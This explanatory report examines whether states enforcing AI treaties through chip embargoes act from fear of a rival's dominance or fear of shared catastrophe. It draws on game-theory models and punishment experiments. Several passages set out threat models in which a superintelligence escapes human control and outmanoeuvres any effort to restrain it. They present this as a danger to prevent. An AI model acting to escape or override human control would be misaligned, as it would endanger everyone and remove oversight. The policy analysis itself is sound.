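# Fear of a rival's dominance and fear of shared catastrophe as motives for enforcing AI agreements

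## The two fears and the enforcement each would motivate

In an international AI agreement, states make promises to each other about which AI systems they will build and on what conditions. Research groups have drafted several, most of them meant to prevent or delay superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. The drafts all face the old problem in international law of what the other parties do when one state breaks its promise.

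A government might want to punish the breach for either of two reasons. It may fear that the violator will pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it afterwards, or that the violator's project will escape control and ruin everyone, including the violator. The penalty could be the same in both cases, but the punished state and the states looking on may see it differently, as the enforcement of a shared rule or as one great power holding another down. Their reaction matters because a state that loses one supplier looks for another, and the penalty's effect then depends on whether the new supplier also refuses to sell.

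### What enforcement consists of

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies three components of international AI agreements: rules that define what the parties commit to, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. A violation is an act that the rules forbid, such as training an AI model with more computing power than they allow. A sanction is a penalty that other states impose in response, usually by refusing trade, finance or travel.

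The state or group of states that imposes the penalties is the enforcer, and the state that bears them is the target. Every other state is a third state, which must choose whether to join, stay out or help the target. The enforcement coalition consists of the states that apply the agreed penalties and do not replace the trade the target has lost. A government that votes for an embargo but lets its own traders replace that trade is not in the coalition.

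Enforcement is legitimate when the people affected believe the enforcer has a right to act. This is separate from whether the enforcement works. A driver may accept that a speeding fine is fair and keep speeding, or resent a roadblock and still stop.

No state appears to have imposed sanctions on another for breaching a binding AI agreement, and as of early December 2026 hardly any such agreements exist. The nearest candidate is a convention that the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on superintelligence. To enter into force, it needs ratification by five states, including at least three Council of Europe members, according to the law journal eucrim. In October 2026, the Dutch government's database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union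 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

Talks on autonomous weapons have made little progress in more than ten years. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They gave an expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Two days later UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). US controls on the sale of AI chips do disadvantage other states, but they rest on American law, not on a promise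 that the target made. Evidence about motive therefore has to come from related cases, such as older sanctions and nuclear treaties, and from theory and experiment.

### The two beliefs, and a third view

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts published statements by AI researchers, executives and strategists into three "doctrines", and the two fears correspond to two of them. The dominance doctrine, which this report calls the dominance belief, is that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. People who hold this belief expect that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the pace of progress will depend on how good the best AI is, so the leader will improve fastest and the gap will widen by itself. They expect the leader to then use its systems for military research.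 The results the paper lists include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate, defences that undercut nuclear deterrence, and massed drone swarms. In this view, the leader eventually gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

The catastrophe belief (the paper's "extinction doctrine") is that advanced AI is likely to escape human control and ruin everyone, including its builder. People who hold it accept most of the chain above, including that superintelligence is possible, perhaps soon, and that AI can speed up AI research. Both camps also agree that a superintelligence with its own goals could outmanoeuvre any human effort to restrain it. They disagree about whether developers will solve alignment, the problem of making such a system do what its operators want, before somebody builds one. The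 builder would rule if developers succeed, but would win nothing if they fail, because nobody would rule. Under either belief, a foreign project of this kind looks intolerable and the time to stop it looks short, so both can lead a government to the same embargo.

On the paper's third view, the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning geopolitics or the basic structure of the economy. Most people who hold this view expect slower progress, though some do not. A government that holds it may worry a good deal about unemployment, concentrated wealth or forged video. But it does not expect a foreign training run to end its independence or its existence, so it has little reason to give up trade to stop one. Amadori and colleagues note that such a country might see a dominance believer's extreme measures as "unnecessary and provocative". This complicates any inquiry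 into motive, since a third state that has no doubts about the enforcer's intentions may still refuse to join a chip embargo simply because it does not believe in the danger.

The taxonomy has limits. It was written by people at ControlAI, which campaigns against the building of superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company. It classifies what experts have written, not what governments think. A reader of the online summary, *Three main views on the future of AI*, objected that it leaves out people who hope to merge with AI, or who expect a superintelligence with alien but benign values. Neither view gives a government an obvious motive for punishing a breach, so the omission matters little here. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Marine Corps University Press, divides opinion more coarsely into "boomers", who expect AI progress to level off, "groomers",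 who expect abundance if humans manage the technology carefully, and "doomers". The doomers include both people who fear an authoritarian regime winning the race and people who fear AI enslaving or destroying humanity. That may be good enough for gauging how alarmed somebody is, but these two groups would write very different enforcement terms.

### Real, stated and perceived motive

The word "motive" covers three things that can differ. The real motive is the reason a government acts. The stated justification is the reason it gives in public. The perceived motive is the reason that targets and third states attribute to it, and legitimacy depends on this one. A government might act from an honest fear of extinction but not be believed, because it leads in AI and would benefit from the target's halt. Another might present rivalry as concern for safety and persuade doubters, at least for a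 while.

A government's real motive may also combine both fears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race for AI dominance endangers all states however it turns out. If the racing state loses control of its AI, everyone's security is at risk; if it keeps control, the AI threatens the survival of other states. A government that reasons this way does not have to decide which outcome is more likely before it acts, and it could cite either fear without lying. They add that states compete because they need to protect themselves, not because they want to dominate. Fearing domination is indeed different from wanting to dominate, but the two may look much alike to the state targeted by enforcement, because both can lead the enforcer to keep its own AI programme running.

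Many of the experts in the taxonomy hedge in a similar way. Some who mainly expect the winner of the race to stay in control still put a significant probability on catastrophe. Others mainly expect catastrophe but accept that the superpowers are racing, and think the race makes things worse by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. A government can also easily slip into a mixed position if it considers its own laboratories careful and its rival's reckless. It may sincerely fear disaster from the rival's training run while seeing no reason to stop its own. Such a government would express the catastrophe belief in its speeches but act on the dominance belief.

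Outsiders can see the terms on which a government enforces an agreement, but they cannot directly observe its reasons. A worked example shows where those terms would differ depending on which fear motivated the government.

### One breach and four questions

Suppose that states have adopted an agreement like the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards misaligned superintelligence as a threat of human extinction. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it in roughly a month, and training the Chinese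 model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that much computation.

Suppose one party secretly carries out a run above the limit, and the others discover it and stop selling it AI chips. They can do this because so few firms make the necessary parts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The embargo blocks new supply but leaves the target with the chips it already owns, and outsiders may not know how many it has. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The embargo would probably have to last for some time, and the governments that host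 the suppliers would have to keep supporting it.

Each fear gives its own answers to four questions about this embargo.

| Question | Enforcer fears a rival's dominance | Enforcer fears shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Does the enforcer stop too? | No: its own lead is the safeguard | Yes: its own runs carry the same danger |
| What ends the penalty? | A secure lead over the target | Proof that the target has stopped |
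| Does an ally's breach count? | Little or not at all | As much as a rival's |
| Whom does the enforcer ask to join? | Allies and friendly suppliers | All states, the rival included |

The two fears differ most in what they imply for the enforcer's own AI programme. An earlier version of the taxonomy, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who proposed that the United States offer China a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would get a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and a nonproliferation regime would follow. The United States would not halt its own programme at any point in this plan. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement and accept it.

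However, an enforcer's refusal to stop its own development is stronger evidence of its motive than its willingness to stop. A government that fears domination and doubts that it can win the race may also welcome mutual restraint, in which the enforcer accepts the limits it imposes on the target, because its rival can't win a race that has been halted. Willingness to stop is therefore consistent with either fear. Refusal is hard to reconcile with the catastrophe belief, unless the enforcer holds the mixed position and trusts its own laboratories.

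A government that fears the target's power has little reason to lift an embargo when the target deletes the offending model, because the target still has its engineers, data centres and ambition. A government that fears the model itself can lift the embargo once inspectors confirm that the run is over and the model is gone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws a comparable contrast between the US chip controls of the time, which it describes as cutting off all access to advanced chips, and a proposed Secure Chips Agreement that would loosen the restriction in return for verified assurances. The length of an embargo is weak evidence of its motive. A trained model is a file that somebody can copy and hide, so even an enforcer with no interest in rank might be slow to feel sure it is gone. A better test is whether the enforcer names a condition that the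 target could meet and still remain a rival.

If the aim is to keep one camp ahead, a government has reason to be lenient about an ally's forbidden run, because the run adds to the camp's strength. The 2025 version of the taxonomy quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies in the United States and other democracies must have better models than China's. Within such a coalition, a breach would be more an embarrassment than a threat. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the builder's nationality is irrelevant. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that somebody else would likely catch up a couple of years into a pause by the two powers without global enforcement. Taken literally, though, the dominance belief is that the winner gains power over everyone else, including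 allies. A government that overlooks an ally's run must therefore think either that the ally cannot win or that it could live under the ally's supremacy. This makes the prediction of leniency weakest for the most capable allies.

The two fears also affect whom an enforcer recruits. An enforcer that fears a rival recruits the rival's competitors first and admits the rival last, on terms already settled, while one that fears the technology needs the rival from the start, as one of the states best able to build it. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at the head of their coalition and aim for global participation, possibly using economic sanctions to persuade reluctant states. They also expect support from governments that do not fear misaligned AI, since a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical upheaval. The members of a wide coalition may therefore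 not share its founders' fear. A coalition that starts narrow would also be weak evidence of its founders' motive, because the states that host the chip suppliers could begin an embargo alone. Whether other states can join later, and on what terms, would be better evidence.

If the legitimacy of enforcement depends on its perceived motive, targets and third states should accept enforcement more readily when its terms match the catastrophe column of the table, and resist it as great-power competition when its terms match the dominance column. It would be evidence against this if third states followed their trade and security ties whatever the terms, or if they resisted an even-handed embargo as strongly as a one-sided one.

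## Game theory: who gains when a violator is stopped

A third state will want to know what it gets in return before it joins an embargo. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work this out. The modeller lists the players, their options and each player's payoff from every combination of choices, then looks for stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Such models can show who would gain from stopping a violator, given the assumed payoffs, but not whether anyone would accept the enforcer's right to act. Still, a state that gains nothing from an embargo has one less reason to support it.

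### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the development of superintelligence as a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to pause, which sets its safety level at 1, or to race, which sets it at 0.85. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The 15% is a judgement, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on that scale. Four other quantities determine what each state will do:

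- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely scores 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is what both states lose if the winner's system escapes. At C = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
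- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build ASI and what it would take. When σ is low, a small lead almost settles the race.

W measures what there is to fear from a rival's dominance, and C what there is to fear from a shared catastrophe. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [own safety − (1 − own safety) × C] + P(lose) × [rival's safety × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's safety) × C].

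Pausing slows a state but does not take it out of the contest. Even if both states pause, one eventually wins, and does so safely. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to a careful slowdown than to a permanent ban.

Suppose the two states are equal, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.57 if C is 1, so the state races, but only 0.45 if C is 2, so it pauses.

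The paper's appendix gives the exact break-even points. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is 0.85, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the equal states above, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning an even contest, each state has its own pair of thresholds. Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes, and the table shows where each falls in these two cases. Their model has no enforcer, so the last column is an inference.

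| Outcome | Stable choices | Equal states | Frontrunner favoured 88 to 12 | Enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 | Against both states |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur | Little, if each can check on the other |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 | Against the laggard |
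| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 | None |

Subversion is the case most like breaking an agreement. Suppose C is 2. When the laggard races against a frontrunner that has paused, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to almost 6%. Stopping the laggard is worth 0.37 to the frontrunner. About 70% of this gain comes from restoring the frontrunner's chance of winning, and about 30% from avoiding the catastrophe. If the frontrunner put C at 10 while the laggard still put it at 2, these shares would be roughly reversed. A third state that does not care which of the two wins would gain only from avoiding the catastrophe.

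Sources seem to disagree about how a close race affects the chance of a pause. Roussel and colleagues write that states are most tempted to sprint when they are evenly matched, while an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. The formulas are consistent with both claims. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, whereas a laggard far behind the frontrunner won't join one until C reaches 3.6. But equal states can also stay stuck in a race until C reaches 8.9. In a mutual pause, the laggard has to settle for a 12% chance of winning, which fits the view of Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

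The thresholds also depend heavily on W, which is a belief about the future. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that advanced AI would allow either a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state could lose the race and still be safe from invasion, so its W would be well below 1. Reducing W to 0.7 for the equal states lowers their thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks its rival is close to a disarming strike may attack first, even if no such strike is technically possible.

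### How much enforcement a shared fear needs

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an ASI treaty would hardly need enforcing. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, a national ASI project gives rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds. Its builders could also lose control of a system stronger than any army, and if they kept control, a handful of people would hold more power than a liberal democracy could check. A government that wants to survive would therefore prefer not to build ASI, as long as its rival doesn't either.

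This makes the race a trust dilemma, which other writers call a stag hunt. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is better whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one side defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but their definition of the game requires this order.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that the prospect of war with an alarmed rival may be enough of a penalty. That is still a form of enforcement, and a dangerous one, but it requires no standing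 coalition.

The stakes determine whether the race has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the condition that separates the two. Let A be the payoff for coming first, B the payoff for coming second, c the cost that both states bear if either one accelerates, and x the chance that a cautious state beats a hasty one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c, and has the structure of a trust dilemma if it is smaller. If a cautious state wins 20% of the time and first place is worth 80 more than second, mutual caution is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 24.

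The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely doom must be for the race to become a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough. Strictly speaking, a treaty then needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says this is true only if each side has enough confidence in the limits on the other.

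Confidence in the other side's compliance is not enough, though, if the two governments disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the risks alike, and they leave differing perceptions to later work, as do Roussel and colleagues. But the thresholds in the Roussel model apply to each state separately, so the model can still be used when perceptions differ. If one of the two equal states puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. Inspections and hotlines cannot solve this, since the second state races because it considers the risk worth taking, not because it suspects its rival.

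*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what it would take to restrain such a state. In the model, both states gain from a mutual pause, but each would gain more from a secret advance. In the main example, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2, a mutual pause 2.5, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Each state can deter the other by monitoring it and threatening to restart its own programme. A 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is just enough to deter it, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5. However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster and the other side would have less time to respond. Monitoring therefore has to intensify until it costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, this happens after about 19 months, and it happens sooner if the two states are closer in computing power.

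The threat to restart must also be credible, and fear of catastrophe makes it less so. In Gan's example, each state values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. Gan says that no evidence guides these values, so it is fair to vary them. If the two values are swapped for one state, so that it cares mostly about survival, a mutual pause is worth 3.85 to it and a secret advance 3.2, so it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival cheats, waiting is worth 3.0 to it and racing only 1.9. It will therefore not restart, and a rival that still has the original values can cheat and get 3.2 without facing a response.

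A government that mainly fears catastrophe is thus a reliable party to an agreement but a weak enforcer when racing is the only penalty available. It needs a penalty that does not add to the danger. A chip embargo would qualify if the rival lost more from it than the 0.7 it gains by cheating. Katzke and Futerman, however, think no realistic commitment between states could alter the payoffs when survival is at stake. But an embargo can also work when the payoffs still favor cheating, because a state that cannot get the chips cannot finish the run.

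Another option is to offer the doubtful state concessions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets the value of a working agreement at 1. A state keeps its word if the value it places on victory, times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times the chance that the first to defect wins, is less than 1. A government that values victory at 1.5 and expects a 10% risk of catastrophe would need about a 74% chance of winning before it defected. One that values victory at 2 and sees no risk of catastrophe would defect at anything better than even odds. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to bring a reluctant leader into an agreement. By the same reasoning, a worried leader could offer them to an unworried laggard. If the laggard valued victory at 2, saw no risk and had a 60% chance of winning, the concessions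 would have to make the agreement worth at least 1.2 to it.

The claim that enforcement is nearly unnecessary holds only if both governments have this fear. Katzke and Futerman openly assume that both do. If the laggard thinks the danger is exaggerated, someone has to stop it or pay it to comply, and either one costs money.

### Who pays for an embargo

In a two-player model, neither player can leave enforcement to someone else. The following example adds other states, using invented numbers for illustration.

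Suppose that stopping a violator costs 50 in total, split equally among the states that take part. The violator's project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every state would lose 100. Stopping the project therefore gives each state an expected benefit of 15, whether or not it takes part.

| States sharing the bill | Cost to each member | Net gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
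|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −35 | 15 |
| 3 | 16.7 | −1.7 | 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Stopping the project costs 50 and saves each state that fears it 15, so at least four states must share the cost for each of them to gain. If twenty states have the same fear, stopping the project saves them 300 in total, far more than it costs. But each state would rather be one of the sixteen that pay nothing while four others cover the cost.

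Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. They call a coalition internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) attributes this literature's grim predictions to free riding. In the example, a coalition of exactly four is stable in both senses. If one member left, the other three would each have to pay 16.7 for a benefit of 15, so the embargo would end and the leaver would lose its net gain of 2.5. A fifth state would not join, because it would pay 10 for protection it already has.

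Doing nothing is stable too, because a state that acted alone would lose 35. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which models how NATO might enforce its norms against a member, has the same two equilibria. Enforcement there succeeds when enough members expect the others to act, and fails otherwise. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to form a coalition, and someone still has to persuade four particular states that they are the ones who must contribute.

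Suppose instead that there is no risk of catastrophe, but a 60% chance that the violator wins the race, which would leave the enforcer 100 worse off. The enforcer gains 60 from stopping the project and loses 50 by enforcing, so it comes out 10 ahead on its own. It does not need partners, and it will not easily find any. A third state that is indifferent between the two possible winners gains nothing from joining the embargo, and if it sells to the violator, joining would lose it that trade. A state that prefers the violator will help it. An ally that fears the same rival does gain from the embargo, but it can see that the enforcer will act anyway, so it too has a reason to leave the embargo to the enforcer.

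Fear of a shared catastrophe gives many states a small interest in enforcement, and each hopes that others will act. Fear of a rival's dominance gives one state a strong interest and the rest little or none. Enforcement is more likely when the motive is fear of a rival, but the enforcer is also more likely to act alone.

The trade-off depends on the size of the risk as well as on who shares it. If the chance of catastrophe were above 50%, every state would gain more than 50, so any one of them would have reason to act alone. If the chance of a damaging defeat were only 40%, the enforcer would gain less than the embargo costs and would need partners. The example also assumes that free riders do no harm by staying out. In a real embargo, an outsider may replace the lost trade, so a coalition of four is not enough unless it includes the states that control the supply.

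A government with both fears could get around the problem. Suppose the violator's project has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 100 for every state. If there is no catastrophe, it has a 60% chance of ending in a victory for the violator, which would be a loss of 100 for the enforcer. Stopping the project is then worth 15 + 0.85 × 60 = 66 to the enforcer, which will act alone, and every other state will gain 15 without contributing. Third states therefore benefit from a great power's rivalry, and might reasonably tolerate the embargo whatever they think of the motive. But the benefit depends on what the enforcer does with its own laboratories.

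### When the enforcer keeps its own project

If the enforcer runs its own project, which also carries a 15% risk of catastrophe independent of the violator's, the chance that at least one project causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or 27.75%. Stopping only the violator cuts this risk to 15%, and stopping both removes it. On the same scale as before, an embargo against the violator alone reduces each third state's expected loss by 12.75, and mutual restraint reduces it by 27.75.

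The difference is large enough to decide whether a coalition forms. Four states that split the cost of the one-sided embargo pay 12.5 each and come out ahead by only 0.25, so even a small loss of trade would put them off. If policing both projects costs twice as much, 100 in all, four states would pay 25 each and still come out 2.75 ahead.

The enforcer could remove the same 12.75 points of risk by closing its own project, without an embargo. Other governments can make the same calculation, so if the enforcer spends 50 on stopping the violator while continuing its own project, they have little reason to think it is acting on their behalf.

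The 27.75% figure assumes that both projects run to the end and that their failures are unrelated. If both would fail for the same reason, such as relying on the same faulty method of control, the total risk is 15% with one project or two, and stopping only the violator does not reduce it. Roussel and colleagues also get 15%, whichever racing state wins, because the race in their model ends when somebody wins and only the winner's safety matters. They acknowledge that the loser might actually go on to build its own system, which would raise the total risk again.

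A serious argument for one-sided enforcement is that an enforcer with no close rival could slow down. If stopping the violator allowed the enforcer to reduce its own risk from 15% to 5%, the total risk would fall from 27.75% to 5%, and third states would get most of the benefit of mutual restraint without anyone restraining the enforcer. But they would be relying on the enforcer's word. To check that it had slowed down, they would need to inspect its data centres, and an enforcer that allowed this would already have accepted much of what mutual restraint involves.

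Third states also have a reason to want mutual restraint that is unrelated to accidents. Under the dominance belief, they too would be at the winner's mercy. Suppose a third state would lose 40 if either side won. It loses 40 whether both sides race and one wins, or the violator is stopped and the enforcer wins. It loses nothing only if neither side builds the system. The earlier claim that an indifferent state gains nothing from stopping the violator therefore holds only for an embargo that leaves the enforcer free to continue. A third state gains more if the enforcer stops too, whichever of the two fears it holds.

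Getting the enforcer to stop is harder, because it is both the coalition's strongest member and a possible violator. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* describes the same difficulty in NATO, where the most powerful member does the coercing. Third states have the most leverage before the embargo starts, while the enforcer still needs their suppliers and votes, so that is the time for them to demand that inspections also cover the enforcer's laboratories.

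## Experiments: how a punisher's motive changes the response

The calculations above show what each state would gain if someone stopped a violator, but not how the violator would react to the enforcer's motive. Laboratory experiments can isolate that reaction by keeping the penalty the same and changing only what the punisher stands to gain from it. Historical cases rarely allow this comparison, because enforcers with different motives usually impose different penalties.

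### The same fee with two different beneficiaries

The closest laboratory test is reported in *Norm-signalling punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024 as *The motive matters*. The 883 participants, all UK residents, played a game in groups of three. Player B chooses between a communal project, which pays everyone £8, and an exclusive project, which pays £12 to B and one other player but £6 to the third. Before B chooses, player A decides whether to attach a £2 fee to the exclusive project. The fee reduces the payoff of both players who profit from that project.

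In one version, A is the player who gets only £6, so A gains if the fee leads B to choose the communal project. In the other version, C, a bystander who makes no decisions, gets only £6, and the fee can help only C.

| B's choice | Payoffs to A, B and C when the punisher loses | Payoffs to A, B and C when the bystander loses |
|---|---|---|
| Communal project | £8, £8, £8 | £8, £8, £8 |
| Exclusive project, no fee | £6, £12, £12 | £12, £12, £6 |
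| Exclusive project, with fee | £6, £10, £10 | £10, £10, £6 |

B's payoffs are the same in both versions. Even after the fee, B earns more from the exclusive project (£10 against £8), so a B who cared only about money would choose it in both.

Nosenzo and colleagues expected the fee to work through stigma, meaning disapproval of the selfish choice. They asked the participants who would later play C to rate how appropriate each choice was on a five-point scale, and to guess how most other people would rate it. They measured stigma as the rating of the communal choice minus the rating of the exclusive, selfish one. In the guessed ratings, a fee that could help the punisher cut stigma from 1.76 to 0.62, while a fee that could help only the bystander raised it from 1.11 to 1.41. In the participants' own ratings, the self-serving fee again reduced stigma, from 1.75 to 0.73, but the fee on the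 bystander's behalf made no significant difference.

The players' behaviour followed a similar pattern. Each B stated one choice in case A imposed the fee and another in case A did not. When the fee could help only the bystander, it raised the share of Bs who chose the communal project from 38.5% to 55.4%. When it could help the punisher, the share barely changed, from 47.2% to 47.9%, because similar numbers of Bs switched in each direction. In that case, 14.1% of Bs chose the communal project only if A imposed the fee, and 13.4% chose it only if A did not. When the fee could help only the bystander, the corresponding figures were 20.9% and 4.1%.

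These percentages represent few people. Each version had about 145 Bs, and the fee backfired on roughly 19 in one version and 6 in the other. In each version, more than 70% of Bs made the same choice with or without the fee.

A simple formula shows how a fee can make things worse. B chooses the exclusive project when

4 − f − kS > 0.

The 4 is the extra £4 that the exclusive project pays, f is the fee, S is the stigma, and k is how much B minds the stigma, in pounds per point. Suppose k is 1. With no fee and a stigma of 4.5, the sum is −0.5 and B complies. If a £2 fee reduces the stigma to 1.5, the sum becomes 0.5 and B violates, because the fee takes £2 from the gain but reduces the stigma by the equivalent of £3.

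Those numbers are only an illustration, since the measured stigma could not exceed 4. The experiment's averages give the same result for a B whose k is 2.5. When the punisher is the loser, the fee raises the sum from −0.4 to about 0.45, which turns a complier into a violator. When the bystander is the loser, the fee lowers it from about 1.2 to −1.5, and the same person becomes a complier.

The formula also implies that motive stops mattering once the fee exceeds £4, because B would then lose money on the exclusive project and would comply regardless of stigma. Nosenzo and colleagues deliberately chose a weak penalty so that money alone would not decide the outcome. A chip embargo that left the target physically unable to finish a training run would resemble the large fee. An embargo on a state that already holds many chips, or can buy them elsewhere, is more like the £2 fee, and the target's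 view of the enforcer could then determine whether it complies.

However, the two versions differ in more than who benefits. When the bystander is the loser, the punisher, A, gives up £2 if the fee fails and £4 if it succeeds. When A is the loser, the fee costs A nothing and takes £2 from C, who has done nothing wrong. B may have been responding to A's sacrifice, or to the harm done to a bystander, as well as to A's motive. The same features tend to occur together in an AI embargo. An enforcer that accepts mutual restraint gives up something of its own, and a one-sided embargo can deprive uninvolved states of trade.

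A also never explained the fee to B, who had to infer the motive from what A stood to win or lose. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the terms of enforcement than about speeches justifying it. A imposed the fee 48.6% of the time when A could benefit, and 24.5% when only the bystander could. This fits the earlier conclusion that fear of a rival makes enforcement more likely. It also suggests a trade-off, because the punishers most willing to act were the ones whose penalty did not work.

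### Punishers who profit

Paying punishers is a cruder way to give them a selfish motive. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people know an enforcer can make money by punishing, they stop treating the punishment as a sign that someone has broken a norm. Punishment then influences behaviour much less.

Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, examined this further with American participants. In their first experiment, 950 people each received $20 and chose whether to keep it or split it evenly with a stranger. For most of them, a third player could then take away $5 or $10, whether or not they had shared. Some learned that this player would earn a bonus for doing so. About 58% of participants shared when there was no punisher and 59% when there was an unpaid one, but only 49% when the punisher was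 paid. The size of the fine made no difference.

The results of a second experiment, with repeated rounds, did not fit the alternative explanation that paid punishers fine everybody, so that sharing gives no protection. Paid punishers fined people who shared 23% of the time and people who kept the money 72% of the time, compared with 8% and 51% for unpaid punishers. Sharing therefore lowered the risk of a fine by 49 percentage points with a paid punisher and by 43 with an unpaid one. On those figures, people had slightly more reason to share when the punisher was paid, yet they shared less. The drop came in the first round, before they had seen what the punisher would do.

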